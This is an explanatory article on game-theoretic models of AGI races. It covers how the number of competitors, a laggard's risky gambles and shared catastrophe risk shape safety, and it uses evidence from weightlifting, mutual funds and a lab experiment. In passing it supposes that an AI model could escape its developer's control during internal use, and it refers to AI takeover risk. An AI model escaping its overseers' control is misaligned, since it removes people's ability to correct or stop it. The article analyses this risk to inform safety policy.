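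*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows the firm down. In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but how this affects the danger of AGI once it is built depends on how many firms are racing.

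The effect changes direction at a critical number of firms. Below that number, the firms expect to gain from achieving AGI. In a market with few firms, extra resources may improve safety because developers have enough to work on both speed and safety, according to an article on the paper by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026). The same result implies that taking resources away from firms in such a market could delay AGI but make it more dangerous.

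Above the critical number, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda argues that a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they were in the market, so they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Quitting would save a firm its costs but would not protect it from a danger its rivals create.

### What one racer's exit does to the others

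If a discouraged racer leaves, the remaining racers may change how much care they take. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, adding firms increases spending on speed, so an exit should favour safety. The model holds the industry's total resources fixed, so this prediction fits best when the departing firm's chips and engineers go to its former rivals.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumes instead that each AI lab has its own computing power. Each lab gains from arriving early and counts only its own share of the danger it adds to the industry. The paper illustrates this with a period in which AI advances from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. It starts from a pessimistic scenario in which three racing labs run a 75% risk of catastrophe, then varies the number of labs.

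| Labs racing | Computing power spent on advancing capabilities | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

When one of three labs leaves the race, the risk therefore falls by 22 percentage points. The calculation assumes that the industry's total danger at any given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs, so the risk falls only because the two remaining labs slow down. They slow down because each is now responsible for more of the total danger and has fewer rivals to take the prize from. The percentages depend on the chosen scenario and are not forecasts.

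A competitor's exit can also make things worse. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), each developer decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, but everyone suffers a catastrophe if the loosest developer crosses an unknown threshold. All developers end up with equally loose restrictions, because any developer stricter than the loosest could relax to match it without adding danger.

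In this model, developers take the most risk when there are two of them, provided that each would gain less from winning than it would lose in a catastrophe, both compared with losing safely. With more competitors, slightly relaxing safety is less likely to decide who wins. An exit that leaves two developers therefore makes them less careful, but a developer left alone has no reason to take risks. The developer that values winning most determines how much risk everyone takes, so its exit can make the others safer. The exit of one that values winning less doesn't have this benefit.

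The models' results differ largely because they combine dangers differently. In Polborn's model, only the least cautious developer's choice counts, so a developer that goes further than the rest causes all the extra danger, however many rivals it has. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each lab's danger adds to the total. When every lab in that paper's model has a fixed danger of its own, competition pushes labs towards speed most strongly when there are three of them and less strongly beyond that, which is closer to Polborn's result. Total risk still rises with each extra lab, up to the five in the calculation, because there are more sources of danger. A trailing lab's exit removes one possible source of disaster if AI systems from different companies can fail separately, but it may remove very little danger if a catastrophe depends on the first system to pass some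 common threshold.

A racer left alone doesn't necessarily stop at once. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* models a race in which a firm that stops can't restart. After its rival stops, the remaining firm keeps developing as long as the growth rate of its profits exceeds the rate of disaster risk. For example, it continues if further development would raise profits by 5% a year and the risk of disaster is 3% a year. It goes at least as far as it would have gone if its rival had never started. A rival that stops late may push it further still, because competing with more advanced technology can make each further advance more valuable. Giving up earlier may therefore do more for safety.

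Most discouraged racers probably slow down before they leave, and a slowdown can have a different effect from an exit. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, when one lab falls slightly behind level rivals, the rivals' chances of winning improve. They then have more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But with three or more labs, the race also becomes closer to an even match between fewer competitors, where each month of lead shifts the odds more, which is a reason to speed up. With two labs, the rival always slows down, but with three, the others do so only if the prize for winning is more than three times what each lab would have without it. They speed up if the prize is smaller than that.

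## Why some trailing competitors take larger gambles

A racer that has fallen behind can also keep working as hard but switch to riskier methods. Suppose a research team can choose between two methods that make the same progress on average. One is dependable, while the other usually yields little but occasionally brings a breakthrough. A team that is behind will lose if both sides progress as expected, so it has a reason to choose the unpredictable method, which is more likely to produce the surprise it needs. An extreme gamble of this kind is called a "Hail Mary", after the long, hopeful throw that an American football team makes when ordinary play can no longer save it.

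### How a wider spread helps the racer behind

Suppose the final margin between two racers follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on the current gap. Its standard deviation measures how far luck tends to move the result. With a standard deviation of 1, about two-thirds of races end within 1 of the expected margin. The trailing racer can double the standard deviation to 2 by switching to a less predictable method that is no better on average.

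| Distance behind | Chance of winning, spread 1 | Chance of winning, spread 2 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 15 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 14 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 6.7% | 6.5 |
| 5 | almost 0 | 0.6% | 0.6 |

A racer that is level gains nothing from the gamble, which is as likely to lose it the race as to win it. A racer that is 5 behind gains very little, because it rarely makes up that distance even with the wider spread. The gain is largest for a racer about 1.4 behind, whose chance of winning rises by about 16 percentage points.

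If the gamble adds an expense, it is therefore worthwhile only for a racer that is a moderate distance behind. Suppose the unpredictable method needs extra equipment, and the racer would give up five percentage points of its chance of winning to avoid the expense. The gamble is then worthwhile only if the racer is between about 0.25 and 3.3 behind.

The answer changes if the unpredictable method slows progress instead of requiring extra equipment. Suppose it leaves the racer another 0.5 behind on average. A racer that is 2 behind still raises its chance of winning from 2.3% to 10.6% by using it, and the unpredictable method gives a better chance than the dependable one at every distance above 0.5. A racer with almost no chance of winning may therefore accept a gamble that slows its average progress but refuse one that leaves average progress unchanged and requires extra equipment.

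The leader has the opposite incentive. A racer that is 1 ahead wins 84% of the time with a spread of 1 but only 69% with a spread of 2, so it wants the spread to be as small as possible.

### Races without a fixed end

The worked example has a deadline, as does the game in *A Stochastic Differential Game with Safe and Risky Choices* (McNamara, 2009). In that game, two players control the spread of their outcomes but not the average, and the position at the final moment decides the winner. Many technology races have no deadline. *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) models a race that never ends and gives conditions under which the leader picks a safe technology and the laggard a risky one.

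Anderson and Cabral (2007), in *Go for broke or play it safe?*, studied a continuous race in which a player's income rises with its lead, between a lower and an upper limit. Patient players play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind. This is probably because a leader near the upper limit has little to gain from a longer lead and much to lose if its rival catches up, while a trailing player near the lower limit has little left to lose. Under a further condition, both sides take risks when neither is far ahead. In an earlier version with the same title, Anderson and Cabral (2004) pointed out that a dominant player then emerges quickly.

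A laggard can also widen the range of possible outcomes by doing something different from the leader. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral 2000) models two firms with fixed research budgets that each choose between two lines of research. Its example is two laboratories deciding which ceramic to test as a superconductor. If both test the same ceramic, it works for both or for neither, and the gap between them stays the same.

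Suppose one ceramic has a 50% chance of working and the other 45%. A laggard that copies the leader's choice of the better ceramic never catches up. If it tests the other one, it gains a step on the leader 22.5% of the time and loses a step 27.5% of the time. It falls further behind on average, but it now has a chance. The leader would like to copy the laggard for the same reason that the laggard wants to differ, so in equilibrium both choose at random, with the leader favouring the better ceramic and the laggard the worse one. (Cabral proved this for a leader that is well ahead and two lines of research that are almost equally promising. If one is much better, both firms take it.)

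Unlike these models, *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) lets the follower quit. Both sides pay a running cost, and only the current leader can win the prize, at a moment nobody can predict. The follower gambles for as long as it stays in the race, even if gambling makes less progress on average than steady work, and drops out once the gap is too large. The worse the gamble, the sooner it quits. If it could not gamble, it would quit at the slightest gap, as in the patent race of Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues.

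A bigger prize keeps the follower gambling until it is further behind. If the gamble offers the same average progress as steady work, a calculation from Liu's equations shows that the follower drops out at a gap about 2.8 times as large when the leader's expected winnings rise from twice its running costs to ten times. Prizes therefore matter more here than in the patent race with visible steps, where even a huge prize could not bring back a follower two steps behind.

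In Liu's model, the leader chooses steady work if the gamble is no better on average, and gambles throughout if it is much better. If the gamble is slightly better, the leader takes it only when the follower is close to quitting, because a success would then end the contest and a failure would do little harm to such a long lead.

Leaders also have a reason to gamble when they face several rivals. Suppose three competitors are level with one period to go, and gambling gives each a result with a spread of 1. If one plays safe while the others gamble, it wins only when both do worse than average, which happens 25% of the time. If it gambles too, it wins a third of the time. With a lead of 1, it wins 71% of the time by playing safe and 63% by gambling, so it should protect its lead. Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024), in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, proved that with two competitors the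 leader plays safe however small its lead, but with three or more it does so only if its lead is large enough. The lead it needs grows with the number of rivals, because one of them is more likely to get lucky.

### Gambling because it feels like losing

So far the racer has gambled because a gamble improved its odds. Prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, gives a different reason. It holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as what they already have or what they expected, and often accept more risk when facing a loss. Even with no rival involved, someone who prefers a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of winning $4,000 may also prefer an 80% chance of losing $4,000 to a certain loss of $3,000. Gambling on the larger loss is worse on average, but it offers a chance of losing nothing.

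The two reasons lead to different predictions. A racer that gambles to improve its odds should stop when no gamble within its means could win the race, but one that gambles because it feels it is losing might go on. Its behaviour would depend on its reference point. Second place may feel like a loss to a company that used to be first and like a gain to one that used to be tenth, even if both have the same odds of winning.

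Sport offers some evidence on reference points, but the two reasons are hard to separate there. Nishihata and Otani (2024), in *Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings*, treated a lifter's current rank as the reference point in amateur bench-press competitions, which pay no prize money. Lifters attempted heavier weights when a higher-ranked rival was within reach, and succeeded less often when they tried to overtake. But they also attempted heavier weights when a lower-ranked rival threatened to pass them, perhaps because they disliked losing a place, or simply because a heavier lift was the way to keep it.

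### Weightlifters in the middle of the field

Elite weightlifting shows more clearly how risk-taking changes with rank. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) studied 3,763 athletes at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. Each athlete has six attempts and must announce the weight before each one. Only successful lifts count, so a heavier weight is a bigger gamble. The announced weight therefore shows how much risk an athlete chose, separately from whether the lift succeeded.

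Better athletes tend to rank higher and lift more, which would distort a simple comparison between ranks. Genakos and Pagliero therefore compared the weights each athlete announced at different ranks within the same competition. Athletes announced 0.40 kg more when they were second than when they were first, and 0.89 kg more when they were sixth. Risk-taking fell again further down, with an increase of 0.56 kg in thirteenth place and none distinguishable from zero beyond seventeenth. Other estimates, which correct for a bias in this comparison, put the increase at sixth place at 1.8 kg or more, about half the usual rise from one attempt to the next.

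This hump resembles the pattern in the worked example, where a gamble is worth taking at middling distances despite its downside. Two other results suggest that the athletes were responding to what they could win or lose. Apart from the step between first and second, the largest difference between neighbouring ranks was between third and fourth, where athletes go from protecting a medal to trying to gain one. Athletes also announced about 1.2 kg more than usual when the rival just ahead was close and the one just behind was far away, and about 1.2 kg less in the opposite situation.

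The drop in risk-taking towards the bottom counts against the idea that everyone who is losing becomes reckless. It doesn't rule out prospect theory, since an athlete in twentieth place may never have expected a medal and so may not feel any loss. The gambles were also modest. Each extra kilogram lowered the chance of a successful lift by about 1.2 percentage points, so even the larger estimate for sixth place implies a drop of only about two points.

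### Fund managers and professional teams

Mutual fund managers, who invest money pooled from many people, face a similar contest because new money flows to the funds that did best over the calendar year. A manager who is behind in June might therefore make riskier investments for the rest of the year, hoping to finish near the top.

In *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996) studied 334 American growth funds between 1976 and 1991. Funds that were losing at mid-year increased their volatility (how much their returns fluctuate) more than funds that were winning. The effect grew stronger as the industry expanded and investors paid more attention to performance.

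Five years later, Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, repeated the test with daily returns, which measure volatility much more precisely than monthly returns, and the effect disappeared. Busse traced the earlier result to a bias in the monthly figures caused by correlation between a fund's returns on successive days.

Even if losing funds end the year with more risk than winning ones, the reason may be that the winners cut their risk. Chen and colleagues compared funds' volatility in the first and second halves of each year, using daily returns from 1999 to 2022 and 58,419 yearly records of funds in 12 investment styles. Funds in the top fifth at the end of June cut their annual volatility by 0.42 percentage points more than funds in the middle, and each extra point of lead went with a further cut of about 0.63 points. Chen and colleagues expected this of leaders protecting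 a large lead.

Contrary to the model's prediction, funds in the bottom fifth also cut their volatility more than the middle group did, by 0.34 points, and those furthest behind cut it most. Chen and colleagues suggest that managers who do badly fear losing their jobs. If so, even managers with no hope of coming first have a reason to avoid coming last. The trailing funds' extra caution faded later in the year, but there was no sign of a general rush into risk.

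A natural experiment with professional teams found no support for the theory that trailing teams take more risk. The teams played two-stage tournaments in which one side started with an advantage, and the theory predicts that the team that is behind will gamble in the final stage because it has nothing left to lose. Brown's golfers, described in the previous section, did not take riskier shots against Tiger Woods either. The best evidence that trailing competitors gamble comes from the weightlifters, who did so mainly when a better place was within reach.

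### When a failed gamble hurts other people

If a company skips safety tests on a powerful AI system to catch up, people who have no part in the race may suffer from the result. In contrast, a weightlifter who fails an attempt loses a chance to score and harms nobody else. A fund manager's failed gamble costs the investors money, but they chose the fund and can leave it.

The gambles in these models change how unpredictable a racer's progress is, while skipping tests or other precautions mainly makes progress faster and adds a chance of disaster. A trailing AI company could take the kind of gamble in the models without reducing safety, for instance by betting its research budget on an unusual method that its rivals have ignored. Its willingness to gamble therefore lowers safety only if the gambles available to it are dangerous, or if it stops caring whether a gamble is dangerous.

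The danger may also fall on the laggard itself, which then has something to lose even when it can't win. *Pause from behind losing heroically*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a laggard that can't reach superintelligence first, whatever it does, might as well lose in a way that lowers the risk of an AI takeover. That argument doesn't apply to the racer that is 3 behind in the worked example, which has almost no chance of winning if it plays safe but a nearly 7% chance if it gambles.

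## When a trailing racer puts everyone at risk

A technology can do harm long before anyone wins the race for it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) points out that pathogens escaped several times from the laboratories of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Its model of a race between two states includes this kind of danger, since either state can cause a disaster that ruins both, whether or not it is ahead.

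### Three levels of knowledge

Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which both states can see. In every period, each state chooses to wait or to deploy some version of the technology. Its knowledge level limits how powerful a version it can build, but it can also build a weaker one that it understands better. At the end of every period, each state has a fixed chance of moving up a level.

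A deployment can succeed and win the race, cause a shared disaster, or achieve nothing, in which case the race goes on. More powerful versions are less likely to achieve nothing. The chance of disaster rises as a state deploys closer to the limit of its knowledge, so a level 1 version is less risky for a state at level 2 than for a state at level 1. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it without danger. If both states deploy in the same period, the more powerful version gets the first chance to succeed or cause a disaster. If the versions are equally powerful, a coin toss decides which goes first.

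Each payoff is 1 lower than in the worked example at the start, which doesn't change anyone's choices. Enmity is always below 1, so a disaster is always worse than losing. Where the model has several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues study the one with the least danger.

### When the laggard deploys early

Suppose the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. If the laggard deploys, it has a 2% chance of success and an 11% chance of causing a disaster, and otherwise nothing happens. Each state has a 1% chance of moving up a level in each period. (The 2% is one value from the range that the paper considers, and the other figures come from its own illustration.)

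It may seem odd that anyone would accept an 11% chance of disaster for a 2% chance of victory. But consider a laggard that expects to lose if it waits. Winning instead of losing gains it an amount equal to enmity, while a disaster instead of a loss costs it 1 minus enmity. It should therefore deploy if

chance of success × enmity > chance of disaster × (1 − enmity).

At enmity 0.9, the left side is 0.018 and the right side is 0.011, so the trailing racer deploys. At enmity 0.8, the left side is 0.016 and the right side is 0.022, so it waits.

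Adding "chance of disaster × enmity" to both sides turns the condition into enmity × (chance of success + chance of disaster) > chance of disaster. Stafford and colleagues call the sum in brackets low-tech performance, the chance that the laggard's inferior technology ends the race in either success or disaster. Since they hold the chance of disaster fixed, higher performance means a higher chance of success.

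Their Proposition 2 uses the same product, enmity × low-tech performance, to compare a race with a gap to a tie at level 2:

- If the product is above a certain threshold, the gap is riskier than the tie.
- If it is below that threshold but more than twice the risk of a cautious deployment (one that stays a level below the state's limit), the tie is riskier.
- If it is lower still, nobody deploys before mastering the technology, and there is no risk in either case.

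The proof assumes that cautious deployments carry little risk, that deployments at the limit carry a moderate risk, and that knowledge grows either slowly enough or quickly enough. In numerical tests, the gap was also at least as risky as the tie under many other conditions, as long as enmity and low-tech performance were high.

The next table applies the model's rules to the example. A cautious deployment by a state at level 2 has a 12% chance of success and a 1% chance of disaster. The risks are new calculations and cover the whole race, not one period.

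| Enmity | Leader | Laggard | Two tied states | Risk of disaster with a gap | Risk of disaster with a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Waits | Waits | Wait | 0% | 0% |
| 0.16 | Waits | Waits | Deploy cautiously | 3.6% | 7.2% |
| 0.8 | Deploys cautiously | Waits | Deploy cautiously | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| 0.9 | Deploys cautiously | Deploys at its limit | Deploy cautiously | 44% | 7.2% |

The trailing racer starts to deploy when enmity reaches about 0.86. At 0.9, deploying raises its chance of winning from about 3% to 9%, and raises the risk of disaster from 7% to 44%. It accepts the added risk because a disaster is only slightly worse for it than the defeat it expects.

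A laggard with worse technology would hold back. If its deployments succeeded 0.5% of the time instead of 2%, with the same risk of disaster, the left side of the condition at enmity 0.9 would fall to 0.0045, well below 0.011. The dangerous laggard is too far behind to expect to win by waiting, but close enough that a gamble could work. Elite weightlifters similarly took their largest gambles when they were in the middle of the field.

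A laggard that catches up becomes more careful for two reasons. It can now deploy something as powerful as before with a 1% risk of disaster instead of 11%. It also expects to win about half the time, so it has more to lose. Deploying at the limit instead of cautiously raises a tied state's chance of success only from 12% to 14%, but raises the chance of disaster from 1% to 11%. In the 2013 model, by contrast, two tied teams take no precautions if there is any enmity between them.

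Stafford and colleagues draw the uncomfortable implication that, when a capable laggard is about to gamble, other countries might make the world safer by helping it catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. They warn against applying this too generally, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. In their model, higher enmity never makes a race safer.

### How the laggard's haste reaches the leader

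The leader can wait if the laggard is also waiting. But if the laggard is deploying a dangerous technology, every extra period brings another chance of disaster, and the leader can remove that danger only by winning first. Under the conditions of Proposition 2, the leader deploys cautiously or not at all when the laggard waits, and either cautiously or at its own limit when the laggard deploys.

In the example, a safe victory is worth 1 to the leader. At enmity 0.9, the leader's position would be worth 0.90 if the laggard held back, but it is worth only 0.49 because the laggard deploys. Winning at once would therefore gain the leader about 0.5 instead of 0.1, which makes a risky deployment easier to justify.

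This motive disappears if a disaster harms only the state that causes it. During the Second World War, accidents during the rapid modernisation of American military aircraft killed more than 15,000 people on American soil, according to a study that Stafford and colleagues cite. A rival had no reason to hurry to prevent those deaths. When the model treats risk as private, racers still cut corners to win, and Propositions 1 and 2 still hold, but no racer deploys early to prevent a disaster by the other.

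Tan (2025) makes a stronger version of the argument in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Suppose two racers could each deploy a system with a 15% chance of catastrophe, and each is sure that the other will deploy if it holds back. Waiting doesn't lower the risk, because a catastrophe is just as likely if the rival deploys. It only gives the rival the prize. A catastrophe would also be equally bad whoever caused it, so its severity doesn't affect the choice.

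Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which racers deploy despite a negative expected value. The region grows as catastrophe becomes more damaging, because more deployments have a negative expected value while the pressure to go first stays the same. Making developers pay for the harm they cause would shrink the region, because only the racer that deploys would have to pay. Sharing the prize would also help, by making second place less bad.

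The danger cancels out of a racer's decision only if its rival would deploy anyway and create the same danger. In the example from Stafford and colleagues, a laggard that holds back reduces the risk of disaster from 44% to 7%, so the danger doesn't cancel out. Tan's argument fits two racers about to deploy similar systems better than it fits a laggard whose crude technology adds a danger of its own.

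### When safer technology makes the laggard bolder

If the risk of disaster is what holds a laggard back, making its technology safer may remove that restraint. Stafford and colleagues show this with a race in which enmity is only 0.3. Both states deploy at their limits when such a deployment has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard waits and the leader deploys cautiously. Above 20%, both wait.

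Cutting the danger of each such deployment from 18% to 16% therefore raises the overall risk of disaster from about 9% to 17%, according to a new calculation from the paper's figures. Further improvements do reduce the risk, because both states are already deploying at their limits. When enmity is high, states start deploying at their limits while the technology is still at a more dangerous stage, so a safety improvement is less likely to raise the overall risk.

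Companies may compensate for safety requirements by speeding up. In the scenario in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, if all three labs had to use 25% of their computing power for safety instead of 5%, they would raise the share used to advance capabilities from 50% to 75%. The risk of catastrophe would still fall from 75% to about 54%, so in this case the extra speed offsets only part of the benefit.

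The paper applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In the model, the audits can reduce risk by increasing safety work, but they don't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from going faster.

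### Four outcomes when states can only race or pause

In the race-or-pause model of Roussel and colleagues, only the winner can cause a disaster. The model has four possible outcomes. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races; in Preemption, both states race; in Safe Harmony, both pause; and in Trust, each will pause if it expects the other to, so they may both pause or both race.

Subversion requires a leader that can pause without giving up much of its chance of winning. If the leader's chance is P when both states make the same choice, its chance when it pauses and the laggard races is

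P ÷ (P + (1 − P) × e^((1 − racing safety) ÷ uncertainty)).

With a racing safety level of 0.85 and an uncertainty of 0.1, the exponent is 0.15 ÷ 0.1 = 1.5, and e^1.5 is about 4.5. A laggard that races while the leader pauses therefore multiplies its odds of winning by 4.5. This lowers a leader's chance of winning from 73% to 0.73 ÷ (0.73 + 0.27 × 4.5), or 38%, but a leader with a 99.3% chance falls only to 97%.

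These two leaders reach different outcomes. The table gives the severity of catastrophe at which each outcome occurs when the rival's safe victory is worth nothing. A severity of 0 means catastrophe is no worse than losing, and 1 means it is as bad as a safe victory is good. The figures are calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Outcome | Leader with a 73% chance | Leader with a 99.3% chance |
|---|---|---|
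| Preemption (both race) | Cost below 2.8 | Never |
| Trust (both pause or both race) | Cost from 2.8 to 4.3 | Never |
| Subversion (leader pauses, laggard races) | Never | Cost below 4.1 |
| Safe Harmony (both pause) | Cost above 4.3 | Cost above 4.1 |

With these settings, Subversion can occur only if the leader's chance of winning is above 79%, and it is most dangerous just above that level. Pausing cuts a leader's chance from 80% to 47%, so the laggard wins more than half the time and the overall risk of catastrophe is about 8%. This happens only in a narrow range of costs, from about 2.9 to 3.1. For a leader with a 99.3% chance, the laggard wins about 3% of the time and the risk is 0.4%.

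More uncertainty, like lower decisiveness, makes pausing easier. When uncertainty doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, two evenly matched states can keep a mutual pause once the harm from a catastrophe reaches about 0.8, half the level needed before.

### Why the models disagree about a hopeless laggard

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a hopeless laggard races unless it regards catastrophe as several times worse than losing, whereas in Stafford and colleagues' model it waits. The results differ largely because the models differ on when recklessness does harm. In an example with invented numbers, a laggard facing a perfectly safe rival has a 0.1% chance of winning if it keeps its safety level at 0.9, and a 0.2% chance if it cuts safety to 0.7. The table shows what each choice is worth to the laggard.

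| Enmity | When the laggard can cause a disaster | Careful | Reckless | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Only if it wins | 0.1008 | 0.1012 | Reckless |
| 0.9 | Whether or not it wins | 0.0908 | 0.0713 | Careful |
| 1 | Either case | 0.0009 | 0.0014 | Reckless |

In the first row, the cut almost never does harm because the laggard almost never wins. If every attempt is dangerous, the same cut raises the risk of disaster by 20 percentage points and the laggard's chance of winning by only 0.1 points. The laggard can realistically expect only to live with its rival's safe victory, and the cut puts that at risk. At enmity 1, the laggard places no value on that victory, so it is reckless in both cases.

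Emery-Xu and colleagues found something similar in a model where the loser's precautions also affect overall safety. When enmity is below 1 and racers know only their own capability, weak racers take more care than they would if only the winner's precautions counted. If enmity is low enough and a large enough share of the danger comes from the loser, every racer of average capability or below takes full precautions. The riskiest racers are then moderately strong, like the capable but frustrated laggard.

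A third possibility is that danger depends only on the most advanced technology in existence, as Fudenberg and Koh assume in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In that case, a trailing racer that rushes adds no danger until it overtakes the leader.

### Which assumption fits AI

Whether a trailing company puts everyone at risk depends partly on what kind of catastrophe is possible. If only the world's most capable system could overpower human control, a trailing company's precautions matter little unless it takes the lead. But companies train, use and release AI systems throughout a race, and some of the dangers of doing so don't depend on who is ahead.

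*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* distinguishes two sources of danger. Training a stronger model is dangerous because nobody yet knows its properties, and this danger grows with each gain in capability. Using a model is dangerous for as long as the use continues. Much like Stafford and colleagues, the paper assumes that a catastrophe of either kind can start at any lab. A model can escape its developer's control during internal use even if it isn't the world's best and hasn't been released.

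The danger still depends on capability, which limits the harm a lab far behind can do. In the paper's scenario, three-quarters of the danger comes from the upper half of the capability scale, so a lab that races at full speed but never passes the halfway point creates about a quarter of the danger it would create by reaching the top. That split is an assumption, but some relation of this kind is plausible. If so, a lab far behind is less dangerous than a model with a fixed risk per attempt implies, and the main concern is a lab just behind the frontier.

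Releasing a model adds dangers that the developer can't easily reverse. Criminals have stolen and used cyberweapons developed by the US government, and Stafford and colleagues note that anyone who steals the code of such a weapon has the weapon itself. Likewise, thieves who copy the files needed to run an AI model have the model. A trailing company with weak security could therefore cause harm without gaining on its rivals, although its model would add less danger if criminals could already get a better one.

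Whether danger remains after a racer gives up also depends on where the danger comes from. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that it comes from developing a technology, not from using it, so the danger ends when both firms stop. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, technology that has advanced faster than safety research stays dangerous during a pause. A company that stops training new models but keeps using its existing ones would be harmless under the first assumption but might not be under the second.

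For accidents, theft and misuse, then, the assumption that every attempt carries risk fits AI better than the assumption that only the winner can do harm. Under it, a racer with no hope of winning has a reason to be careful, but only if it believes its own systems are dangerous. If it thinks only the leader's systems could cause a catastrophe, it will see as little reason to hold back as the laggards do in models where only the winner can do harm.

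The choice of assumption also changes how much a leader can reduce the risk by pausing alone. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a leader with a 99.3% chance of winning cuts the risk of catastrophe from 15% to 0.4% by pausing, even though the laggard keeps racing. In the three-lab scenario, if one lab almost stopped its capability research and the others carried on as before, the risk would fall only from 75% to about 61%. The paper finds that the others would slow down somewhat in response, but the risk would remain far above the 6% the three could reach by slowing down together.

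## Experiments and data on speed against care

The models give conflicting predictions about competitors who are hopelessly behind, so this section looks at how real competitors choose between speed and care. The earlier evidence on athletes, fund managers and patent-race subjects doesn't show this, because they had no precautions to drop. The closest evidence comes from a laboratory race with safe and unsafe moves, and from the records of scientists racing to publish.

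### A race between two invented companies

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, put them in pairs and asked each to run a company in a race for technological supremacy. Their main analysis covers 338 people. In each round, both players choose at the same time between a safe move, which takes their company forward 1 step, and an unsafe move, which takes it forward 1.5 steps. The race lasts at least five rounds and from then on has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so players don't know which round will be the last. The player with more steps at the end wins 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

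Playing unsafe also earns a player 1.4 units more in each round, whatever the rival does. But at the end, the winner may suffer a setback that wipes out everything they have earned. The chance of a setback is the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. In the 60% group, a winner who played unsafe half the time therefore has a 30% chance of losing everything.

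Only players who win or tie face this risk. A loser keeps its earnings from the rounds however reckless it was, much as a loser's low safety has no effect in *Racing to the Precipice*. With a maximum risk of 90%, a player can even earn more by losing on purpose. Against a rival who always plays unsafe, a player who does the same ties and can expect about 7 units, because the setback usually takes everything. A player who makes one safe move and then plays unsafe finishes half a step behind, so it avoids the setback and can expect about 17 units.

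### What the players responded to

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to affect how often they played unsafe. The results supported neither prediction. Players chose the unsafe move 56% of the time in both groups, and their choice of gamble did not usefully predict how they would race.

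The researchers then added the 10% group, which played unsafe 64% of the time. But 69% of that group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group, and the difference in unsafe play between the two groups is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk. People seem to have reacted very little to the size of the danger.

The remaining findings are exploratory and more likely to be flukes, because the researchers looked for them after the registered predictions had failed. The strongest pattern was that players followed their rivals. Among players who had just made a safe move, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

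Even this result is weaker in the analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered, which gives each pair its own baseline. The figure in that analysis is about 1.3 and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players were reckless throughout.

### Being ahead and being behind

The evidence that falling behind makes players reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both sides played safe, each extra step of lead was associated with 26% lower odds of an unsafe move. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048) and comes from an analysis that accounts for each player's first move. Without that adjustment, the reduction is 21% and not significant (p = 0.113).

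The effect also depends on what had just happened. These figures are calculated from the coefficients of the version with the significant result.

| Previous round | Change in the odds of an unsafe move for each extra step of lead |
|---|---|
| Both played safe | −26% |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | −8% |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | +19% |
| Both played unsafe | +23% |

So being ahead was associated with more caution only among players who had just been cautious. Among those who had just played unsafe, it was associated with more unsafe play, and the difference between the first and third rows is significant (p = 0.011). In simpler versions of the analysis that ignore the previous round's combination of moves, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to play unsafe than those behind, but that difference could be due to chance.

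A deeper problem is that players' positions result from their own earlier choices. Both sides play the same number of rounds, so the player who is ahead has always made more unsafe moves. Leaders have therefore taken more risks than the laggards they are compared with, and controlling for the first move removes only part of that difference.

For the same reason, it is no surprise that winners played unsafe more often than losers. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports a difference of 16 percentage points in the same data. Over a race of average length, that is about one and a half extra unsafe moves, or three-quarters of a step, so most races must have been fairly close.

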